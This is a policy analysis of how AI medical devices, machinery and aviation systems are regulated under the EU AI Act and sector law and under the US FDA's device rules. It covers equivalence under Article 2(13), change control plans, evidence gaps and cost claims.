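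Both laws require the company to keep monitoring a device after selling it. Under the MDR it collects reports of faults and harm, and the AI Act adds a monitoring plan that draws on logs and on data from hospitals. Monitoring matters most for software that continues to learn, which can develop biases that no test before sale could have found. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan. Incident reporting is one area where the AI Act already defers to device law. A maker of medical devices has to report a serious incident under the AI Act only if it involves a breach of fundamental rights, since the MDR has its own reporting system for harm to patients.

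Changes to the model are harder to handle, because any retraining could mean a new assessment. The AI Act lets a provider describe certain changes in advance, so that making them later doesn't require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans. MDCG expected future EU guidance on them to build on work by an international forum of regulators.

The exemption for systems already on the market may discourage companies from improving them, since a significant design change ends the exemption. A company developing a better model would have a reason to keep selling its existing one.

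### The dispute over a single route

Within a month, the European Commission made two different proposals on whether devices should stay under both laws. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk requirements but left them applying directly to devices. On 16 December, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), a revision of the MDR and IVDR, would have moved both device laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the AI Act and the product law apply together, to Section B, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly.

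The amount of protection lost through the move would have depended on what the Commission did next. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a new Article 5(8) of the MDR would have obliged the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopted further rules on devices. Assessors of AI devices would also have had to meet some of the AI Act's conditions. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD took this to mean that the requirements would effectively move into Annex I of the MDR, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, was more cautious, pointing out that the high-risk requirements would not apply to devices unless a later Commission act applied them.

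The cautious reading seems better, because taking requirements into account is a weaker duty than copying them, and a manufacturer would have had nothing to comply with until the Commission acted.

Parliament went further than the Commission, voting on 26 March 2026 to abolish Section A and move all its laws, including those on devices, to Section B. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute, identifies this as Amendment 44. The vote set only Parliament's opening position, and the Council, which represents the member states, still had to agree. On the same day, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point* that the hardest issue in the talks would be how the AI Act relates to sector law. Germany was pressing for sector rules to take precedence.

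MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association for device makers, reports that the talks on 28 April failed and that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 6 May. The deal followed the Council's preference for keeping both laws, except that machinery moved to Section B after German pressure. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe argues for a single route. It says the MDR and IVDR already contain rigorous requirements designed for medical products, so adding the AI Act's obligations "does not raise the bar". It also says the second layer makes compliance more complex and expensive, and could delay patients' access to new technology. It would prefer to put the AI requirements inside the MDR and have the MDR's assessors check them.

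This position is more moderate than it first sounds. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published in April, MedTech Europe had praised Parliament for keeping the safeguards on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging, and warned that simplification could have removed them. But if those safeguards are worth keeping, they must add something the MDR lacks, which makes it hard to argue that they don't set a higher standard. The association's objection to duplicated procedures is stronger, although the law had already removed much of the duplication, with one file, one quality system and one assessment. The remaining risks are that authorities will interpret the two texts differently and that assessors will need approval under both.

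The case for keeping the AI Act in force rests mainly on MDCG's observation about AI-specific risks. The European Union's amending regulation adds an argument about consistency. The AI Act aims to give health, safety and fundamental rights the same high level of protection across products, and a hospital shouldn't get weaker safeguards on bias from its scanner software than a bank's customers get from a credit model. Keeping the Act in force also avoids a gap, because moving a law to Section B before anyone has written the matching requirements leaves a period when neither they nor the AI Act's requirements apply.

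Supporters of a single route have a good answer to the timing problem: a deadline for writing the requirements into device law, like the one lawmakers set for machinery. The December proposal for devices, as Gleiss Lutz describes it, contained only a duty to take the requirements into account. I think the disagreement comes as much from that weak drafting as from any principle, because a device law that contained all of Articles 8 to 15 would protect patients about as well as the present arrangement.

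### Article 2(13) and the test of equivalence

Negotiators left devices under both laws but created a way to reduce the overlap, in a new Article 2(13) of the AI Act. It covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems, and Articles 17 to 25, which deal with quality management, record-keeping, the correction of faults and the duties of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. The Commission may limit a particular requirement in these articles under two conditions:

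1. A product law in Section A protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question.
2. The limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems benefit, which requirements are reduced, by how much and on what conditions. Parliament and the Council can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts, the other main kind of Commission rule. Companies' requirements stay the same until such a delegated act is in force.

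Several parts of the AI Act lie outside these articles, so the Commission can't limit them in this way. They include the hospital's duties as deployer, the plan for monitoring the device after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Risk management under Article 9 is a good requirement to try the test on because the MDR appears to match it closely. Both laws require a continuous process that identifies risks, reduces them and updates the analysis as reports come in. Suppose that in a clinical study the tumour detector finds 920 of 1,000 cancers, or 92 per cent. It finds 665 of the 700 cancers in men and 255 of the 300 in women, so it misses 5 per cent of cancers in men and 15 per cent in women.

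Under the MDR, the company weighs that risk against the benefit. If radiologists working alone would have found only 80 per cent of the cancers in women, the software helps women as well as men, and the company can argue that the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. On health and safety, the MDR is arguably more protective than the AI Act, because it requires clinical evidence that the AI Act does not.

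Article 9 also requires the company to treat the difference between men and women as a possible risk to the fundamental right not to suffer discrimination. The MDR has no equivalent duty. An assessor applying it may well notice the difference, since MDCG wants the data to reveal subgroups for which a model underperforms, but will judge it as a matter of clinical performance. So the first condition holds for health and safety but not for fundamental rights. Because the text allows a limitation only "to the extent that" the protection is equivalent, the Commission could relieve device makers of Article 9 for health and safety while keeping it for fundamental rights.

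The wording complicates this result. The first condition refers to health, safety "or" fundamental rights, so a manufacturer could argue that a law matching Article 9 on safety alone replaces it altogether. I doubt a court would agree. Article 9 protects all three, so a law that covers only two is not equivalent to it, and dropping the third would lower the overall protection, which the second condition forbids.

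The other problem is whether benefits can count in judging a risk "acceptable" under Article 9, as they can under the MDR. If they can't, Article 9 is stricter than the MDR, and the MDR fails the test even on safety. If they can, the two laws match. The Commission would have to settle what Article 9 means before it could compare them.

Despite this work, the company would save fairly little on Article 9, because it may already run a single risk process for both laws and would still have to analyse fundamental rights. Quality management under Article 17 looks more promising, because the MDR already requires a documented system with much of the same content. Logging under Article 12 probably fails at once, because the MDR has no comparable requirement for software to record its own operation.

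In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments gave more time but left the AI Act's problems in place, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description for medical devices so far. It could change under Article 2(13), but only if the Commission finds more equivalence than the example above suggests.

### Assessor capacity and the revision of the MDR

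The shortage of assessors is a more immediate worry for device makers than any single article. The Commission's revision proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, reports 51 notified bodies under the MDR, 19 under the IVDR, and bottlenecks in certification. Older devices also need new certificates under the stricter rules. Lawmakers extended the deadline for them to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, because manufacturers weren't ready and critical devices might have disappeared from the market.

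Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, describes backlogs, slow assessments and effects on the availability of some products. She heads regulatory affairs at InnoScot Health and so has the perspective of those who want devices approved, but the official evaluation found similar problems. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*, which covers a ministers' discussion in June, lists the unavailability of certain devices among the problems that the revision should solve.

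All of this evidence concerns the MDR. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to any device, so they can't have caused the backlog, although some firms may be holding back products in anticipation. The AI Act will probably add work for assessors who are already behind. The total of 51 includes all organisations, even any with no staff who can judge a training dataset.

The 2026 amendments let existing device assessors check the AI Act's requirements if they have already shown that they are independent and competent enough. These assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028. They can make a single application for both laws only if the device law provides for one.

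The introductory part of the amending regulation describes the assessors' interim power as lasting for those 18 months, so it would end about six months before the requirements start to apply on 2 August 2028. The article itself sets only the deadline for assessors to apply. Which reading is correct matters to any assessor that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision in August 2028, and to its customers. The roughly six months before that date also fall between the two deadlines for recertifying older devices.

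Lawmakers may yet change the whole arrangement, because they are still negotiating the revision of the MDR. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) reports that in June the Council supported the proposal's aims but needed more work before it could take a position. Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

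The Council adopted its position on 8 December. That day TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies, issued a statement, *Medizinprodukte*, welcoming some of the progress but warning of fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. It would prefer lighter, cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality to lower requirements for everyone. Its members earn their income from these checks, so the warning is partly self-interested, but they also know the technical files first-hand.

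MedTech Europe said in May that it would use the revision to pursue the single route it had failed to get in the AI Act. If it succeeds and the device laws move to Section B, Article 2(13) will no longer apply to medical devices, because it covers only laws in Section A. The Commission could therefore spend much of 2027 working out which parts of the AI Act the MDR already covers, and the result could be obsolete before August 2028.

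## AI medical devices in the United States: a sector code on its own

In the United States, the company with the tumour detector faces one law instead of two. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates its software under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, with no general AI law behind it. Congress wrote most of the Act's device provisions in 1976, and the FDA has adapted them to AI mainly through non-binding guidance documents. A company can take another approach if it meets the statute, but probably few stray far from the guidance, because the FDA's reviewers work from it.

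### The device definition and the three routes to market

A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Intended use matters more than technology. For example, software that analyses images of the retina is a device if it is meant to detect eye disease, but not if it is meant to identify people at the door of a secure building.

*FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, counts how many entries on the FDA's list of AI devices came through each of the three routes to market.

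| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Entries on the AI list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one, called the predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Controls written for this type of device make it reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
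| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, the riskiest | The device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | 21 (1.3%) |

The tumour detector would probably take the 510(k) route, since similar detectors are already on sale. This route is quick, but it judges the detector against an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate finds 90 per cent of cancers, a new detector that also finds 90 per cent may well count as equivalent, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. The FDA deals with new dangers through the De Novo route, where it writes requirements for the new type of device, such as particular performance tests. Later makers can then use that device as their predicate.

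Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a related device cleared. In exchange, the maker would monitor its products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The FDA rejected the request in a final order of 17 September because neither the petition nor the public comments had shown that review before sale was unnecessary (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). The order covers software that helps detect or diagnose cancer, so the tumour detector still needs clearance.

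### Changing a model after clearance

A model that reads scans can become less accurate even if no one changes it, for example when hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients. Retraining can fix this, but it can also make the model worse for some patients while improving its average performance. Device makers generally have to file a new application when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that retrained its model twice a year might need to file two applications a year, and would be tempted to keep the old model instead.

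A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The maker submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The law firm Ballard Spahr's Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, trace the legal basis to section 515C of the statute. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current final guidance, applies to all three routes and recommends that a plan have three parts. The tumour detector's plan might look like this, with invented figures:

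1. **Description of modifications.** Every six months the company will retrain the model on scans from two more makes of scanner. The purpose of the software will not change.
2. **Modification protocol.** The company will test each new version on a set of scans that it never uses for training, containing 700 cancers in men and 300 in women. The new version must find at least 92 per cent of the cancers overall, 95 per cent of those in men and 85 per cent of those in women, without marking more harmless nodules than the old one.
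3. **Impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk that a more sensitive model leads to needless biopsies, and explains how the tests control those risks.

Suppose the first retrained version finds 690 of the cancers in men and 250 of those in women. That is 940 out of 1,000, up from 920 for the original. But the rate for women has fallen from 85 to 83 per cent, so the company can't release the version under the plan. The next version finds 672 of the cancers in men (96 per cent) and 273 of those in women (91 per cent). If it also passes the test on harmless nodules, the company can release it without another application. If the company wanted the software to look for liver tumours as well, it would have to apply to the FDA again, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

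The thresholds are hard to set. With only 300 cancers in women, a drop from 255 detected to 250 could easily be chance, so a strict threshold will sometimes block a good update and a loose one will sometimes let a bad one through. Reusing the same test scans every six months also makes the results less trustworthy, because the company will gradually choose versions that happen to do well on them. A reviewer can raise both problems before the company has an update waiting for release.

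General frameworks describe this risk only broadly. Almost any retraining policy would fit the measure and manage functions of NIST's AI RMF. The AI Act also allows plans for future changes, but the EU has not yet specified what a good plan for a medical device contains. In a change control plan, the maker and the regulator agree on a pass mark for one product, defined by the errors that matter to its patients. I think this is the best argument in the American system for a standalone code.

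Plans are optional, though, and once the FDA approves one, it doesn't review each update made under it. Users should at least know that the software may change, because the labelling has to tell them the device has an authorised plan, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

### The number of devices and the evidence behind them

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 343 entries when it launched, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported at the time, and 1,614 after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 6 devices authorised in 2015, 114 in 2020, 235 in 2024, 335 in 2025 and 181 so far in 2026. The 2026 figure will rise as the FDA adds devices whose summaries it has not yet published. About three-quarters of all the devices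 are in radiology.

These numbers count authorisations, so one product can be counted more than once. GBrain MRI, a program for brain scans, appears in April 2025 and again in August. The list also leaves out some devices because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms, as FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. According to the same page, the summaries omit most of what a maker may submit. The list gives the date, submission number, device, company, medical specialty and product code. It has no column for the patients on whom the maker tested the device, or for how well the device has worked since launch.

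RAPS (2025) reports on a study by Siontis and colleagues, who assessed all 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to 31 August 2024. All but 26 had come through the 510(k) route. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the maker reported no clinical performance study.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of each AI medical device cleared up to 5 December 2025.

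| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Study of outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62 per cent) were observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and few subgroup analyses, and they often excluded vulnerable people. Lunde blames this partly on the 510(k) route, since a maker that only has to match a predicate has little reason to pay for a trial.

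The figure of 3 devices overstates the problem, because many entries are scanners or programs that sharpen images, and nobody would run a trial to measure their effect on deaths. The search could also have missed trials registered under another product name. But for software that looks for cancer, 34 prospective trials across the whole list is very few, and the summaries don't make up for the lack of trials. A hospital that treats mostly women may be unable to find out from a summary whether a cancer detector misses more cancers in women, even if the maker measured this and told the FDA.

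### Software that the device rules leave out

In 2016 Congress removed some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

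The tumour detector fails the first condition because it analyses scans. Software that reads the radiologist's written report might pass.

The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version on software that gives a single recommendation. Under the earlier version, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

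| Purpose of the software | Rules not enforced | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
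| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Does so for acute pain after an injury |

The law firm Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 rule wanted it changed because it made developers invent options even where medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Extra options that nobody would recommend don't help a doctor. Many also thought the FDA had claimed more authority than Congress intended, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

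The same Covington note points out that the FDA never defines "clinically appropriate" and that the agency has changed only its enforcement of the statute, not its reading of it. A later FDA could therefore reverse the policy without asking Congress, which is a risk for any company whose product depends on the policy.

The FDA's own account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, supports a better objection. The agency uses this bias to justify keeping urgent decisions under device rules, since a rushed doctor can't check the software's reasoning. But a doctor with fifteen patients waiting may not check it either, and a single answer gives them nothing to compare it with. Language models make this worse, because a doctor can look up the guideline behind a conventional program's advice but often can't retrace how a language model arrived at its answer.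 A tool built on a language model may well fail the fourth condition, but its developer makes that judgement first, and a developer who decides that the tool passes doesn't have to file an application.

So the boundary depends more on the type of data and the urgency of the decision than on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong chemotherapy recommendation and a missed tumour could both kill a patient.

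The FDA draws the boundary more generously for wellness products, such as watches and fitness apps. Under its revised policy of January 2026, it will not focus on products in this category that measure things like blood glucose. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports the change and links it to the administration's aim of deregulation. The policy spares makers of low-risk products a process designed for hospital equipment, but a user who gets a reassuring but wrong reading may put off seeing a doctor.

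Chatbots are the hardest case. Software that gives patients or caregivers medical recommendations counts as a device, because the 2016 exclusion covers only software for professionals. The FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if it considers the risk low. But the definition depends on intended use, so a general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical purposes can fall outside it, even if many people ask it about chest pain. A symptom checker sold to the same people may need clearance. In a discussion paper published on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

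Outside the device rules, the main federal protection is the ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. State consumer protection and negligence laws also apply, and a doctor who follows bad software advice can face a malpractice claim. These laws apply mostly after someone has been misled or hurt. None of them generally requires a developer to prove before launch that its software's advice is sound, so patients lose that protection when software falls outside the device rules.

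### How far the code stands alone

The FDA's fullest guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". The agency published it in January 2025, and it covers a device's whole life from design to maintenance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft on generative AI. The year before, the FDA had put the device guidance on a second-tier list of documents to finish if resources allowed.

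Trade associations for device makers have asked for changes to the draft, which they say suits complex AI and ignores simpler systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. The draft's example of a public summary includes a model card, a short standard description of what a model does and how well it performs. Makers have less reason to publish one until the guidance is final, so the delay could prolong the gaps in the public summaries.

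The code does draw on outside work. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice, such as keeping test data separate from training data and testing on patients similar to those the device is meant for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, later issued its own version. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) describes the FDA's draft guidance as building on these less formal recommendations.

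But the FDA borrows selectively. It chose not to use the IMDRF's risk categories when it interpreted the four conditions for decision support in 2022. The law firm Akin's *FDA issues key guidance updates for digital health and wellness* reports that in January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance adopting the forum's principles for the clinical evaluation of software. Three weeks later, the agency's new decision support guidance still listed the forum's document on clinical evaluation among the policies it intends to be consistent with.

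Device regulators wrote all these principles for devices, so the American code doesn't inherit from a general AI framework by using them. The FDA can also drop them, so American device makers are more exposed to a policy change at one agency than to a change in any framework.

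## Machinery and aviation in the European Union: general requirements written into sector law

The 2026 amendments gave machine makers the single compliance route that medical device makers had asked for. The European Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law by a fixed date. Aviation law has taken a looser version of this approach since 2024, and the EU's aviation regulator has already drafted detailed rules.

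### The transfer into the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety rules for machines sold in the EU, from forklifts to industrial robots. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and already covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. The Commission hadn't planned to amend it. The title of the original proposal, as published by the European Union, names only the AI Act and the aviation regulation as laws to amend. Negotiators added machinery later, under German pressure.

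The final text moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not the AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses). The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

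*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two European trade union leaders, gives the example of a forklift with an AI system that detects people and brakes in an emergency. The delegated acts must cover the following parts of the AI Act. The examples in the last column are invented.

| AI Act | Subject | What it could mean for the forklift's maker |
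|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | The high-risk requirements, such as data, logging and human oversight | Testing the brake on people half hidden behind boxes |
| Article 17 | Quality management | A documented procedure for approving a retrained model |
| Article 19 | Keeping logs | Storing records of what the system detected before a collision |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Collecting reports of near misses from warehouses |
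| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Telling the authorities when the brake fails to stop for someone |

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission must ensure that the "relevant" requirements "are reflected" in machinery law and that protection is consistent with the AI Act. This duty is stronger than the one in the December 2025 proposal for medical devices, which only required the Commission to take the requirements into account. The Commission could still decide, for example, that checking training data for bias matters little for a brake. That would be a mistake, because if the camera that triggers the brake was trained mostly on upright adults in bright vests, it may miss someone kneeling in dark clothes.

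Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their systems meet the new AI requirements in machinery law.

Those standards are late too. In early 2025 the European standards bodies were working on about 35 items for the AI Act (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, *European AI Standards*, 2025). AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random, it depends on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). The process has also drawn criticism for being closed. In late November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

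### What counts as a safety component

The Annex I test for high-risk status still decides which AI systems the new requirements cover, and it often turns on whether the system is a "safety component" of the machine. The 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of that term. A component qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

1. **Purpose.** The provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
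2. **Failure.** Its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Both tests were already in the AI Act, but the Act didn't define "safety function". Companies found the old wording alarmingly broad. Transport firms told Kilian and colleagues that nearly all their dynamic systems, even route planning, would count as high-risk. The new text ties the safety function to the purpose the provider sets. It also excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or quality control, unless they meet the failure test.

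No authority has ruled on forklifts yet, but the text seems to lead to these results.

| AI function on the forklift | Purpose test | Failure test | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking when a person steps out | Met | Met | Yes |
| Setting the speed to move more pallets an hour | Not met | Met, if a fault could make the truck go too fast | Yes |
| Choosing routes that save battery | Not met | Not met, if another system prevents collisions | No |
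| Reading labels on pallets | Not met | Not met | No |

The brake exists to prevent injuries, so a manufacturer shouldn't be able to keep it out of the high-risk category by calling it "driver assistance" and arguing that its failure leaves the driver no worse off than in an ordinary forklift. AI-supported braking is high-risk under the current wording, but Ståhl and Romani worry that any further narrowing could change that. The speed controller is more exposed because it qualifies only through the failure test, and it would no longer be high-risk if lawmakers removed that test.

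### Where the €600,000 comes from

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the deal on machinery the day after negotiators reached it. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the move saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. It cites the study by Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations about AI standards.

That study doesn't contain the figure, but the amounts that make it up appear in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article DIGITALEUROPE's director general published two months earlier. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) put the initial cost for a 50-person firm at between €320,000 and €600,000. A reference note lists €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, which add up to the higher estimate.

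| Amount | Who reported it to Kilian and colleagues | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | Legal technology companies | The top of a range for yearly compliance costs, €200,000 to €300,000 |
| €200,000 | A medical technology company | Estimated cost of certification, said to exceed this amount |
| €100,000 | AI providers | Expected yearly cost of dedicated compliance staff |

The €600,000 figure adds up costs reported by different kinds of company, none of which the study identifies as a machine maker. It probably counts some costs twice, because a legal technology firm's yearly compliance bill is likely to include its compliance staff. Kilian and colleagues' own range is €100,000 to €300,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI website, puts costs for smaller firms at about €200,000 a year or more.

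The lower figure of €320,000 may be too high for many manufacturers. Bonefeld-Dahl takes it from a 2021 study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that later complained about another group's use of its numbers. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that setting up a quality management system could cost €193,000 to €330,000, but that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount. Manufacturers told Kilian and colleagues that they expected the AI standards to fit closely with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which suggests that many already have part of such a system.

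Even if the total cost estimate is correct, moving the AI Act's requirements into machinery law would save only the part spent on duplicate work. Suppose a forklift maker would spend €200,000 in the first year on complying with the AI Act, including €50,000 on repeating work it had already done under machinery law, such as rewriting the same risk analysis for a second file. The move would save the €50,000, but the maker would still have to spend the other €150,000 once the delegated acts apply, unless the Commission weakens the requirements. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't estimate how much of the cost is duplication.

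The association also says that manufacturers will no longer face a "double conformity assessment", but the AI Act already let the assessment of Section A products follow the product law's procedure. EUROGIP describes a narrower benefit, for a manufacturer that would have assessed an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law.

Bonefeld-Dahl's best evidence is a single case. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at a factory at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell them from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements, including bias evidence, penetration testing and monitoring after sale. This was a real loss, since false alarms cost money and the camera might have been as safe as the barriers. But the camera needs the testing, because the machine keeps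 running if it mistakes a crouching worker for a dog. Most of the requirements on the manufacturer's list would return in the delegated acts. One of them, the data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law and is unaffected by the move.

The remaining benefit is harder to estimate in money. A forklift maker will deal with one law, one set of definitions and authorities that know machines, which may matter more to a small firm without a legal department than the cost of any single document.

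### Whether workers are left in limbo

Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the move. They argue that the AI Act's safeguards for machinery are now on hold until August 2028, with no guarantee of what will follow. They say the move created an avoidable risk because the Act already had ways to prevent duplicated paperwork.

The dates weaken part of this argument, because Section A products are waiting until 2 August 2028 too.

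| | Lifts and toys (Section A) | Forklifts (Section B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2028 | Product law alone | Machinery law alone |
| From 2 August 2028, if the Commission is on time | Product law and the AI Act | Machinery law with AI requirements |
| From 2 August 2028, if the Commission is late | Product law and the AI Act | Machinery law alone |

Until August 2028, a forklift driver is no worse off than someone using a lift, because the general delay postponed the AI Act's requirements for both by a year. The requirements for lifts will then start automatically, while those for forklifts depend on the Commission finishing its work.

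Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission would need to adopt it by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Most of the companies interviewed by Kilian and colleagues thought that complying with just one standard typically takes 12 months, so manufacturers would need the requirements to be published by the summer of 2027. The unions' demand for an early timetable with milestones is therefore reasonable, and manufacturers should want the same thing.

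Ståhl and Romani are also right that standards can't fill a gap in the law. If the delegated acts are late, machinery law will have no AI requirements, so a manufacturer can follow every AI Act standard and be presumed to meet requirements that don't yet exist. A competitor could ignore the standards but would still have to follow the general machinery rules.

Another gap, in the duties of deployers, could remain after the deadline. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and, if they are employers, to tell workers before using it. A warehouse company no longer has these duties for AI in its forklifts, and Article 26 isn't among the articles the Commission must write into machinery law. The omission is understandable, since machinery law mostly covers what manufacturers sell. The employer must still follow general workplace safety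 law but no longer has a specific duty to tell workers about the AI.

The delegated acts will also have to specify how older models are treated, because the amendments to the Machinery Regulation contain no equivalent of the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market.

### Article 108 and the aviation proposal

The AI Act was designed to apply its high-risk requirements to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take those requirements (Articles 8 to 15) into account, while respecting the sector's technical features and leaving its authorities and approval procedures alone. The 2026 amendments added the same clause to seven more articles of the aviation regulation to fix an omission.

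The aviation instruction is weaker than the machinery clause. It doesn't require consistent protection, set a deadline or mention Articles 17, 19, 72 or 73. But aviation had a head start, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was already writing guidance on AI before the Act existed.

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a way of meeting a rule that the regulator has approved in advance. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, the notice covers the lower levels of AI authority, and a second notice was expected in 2026.

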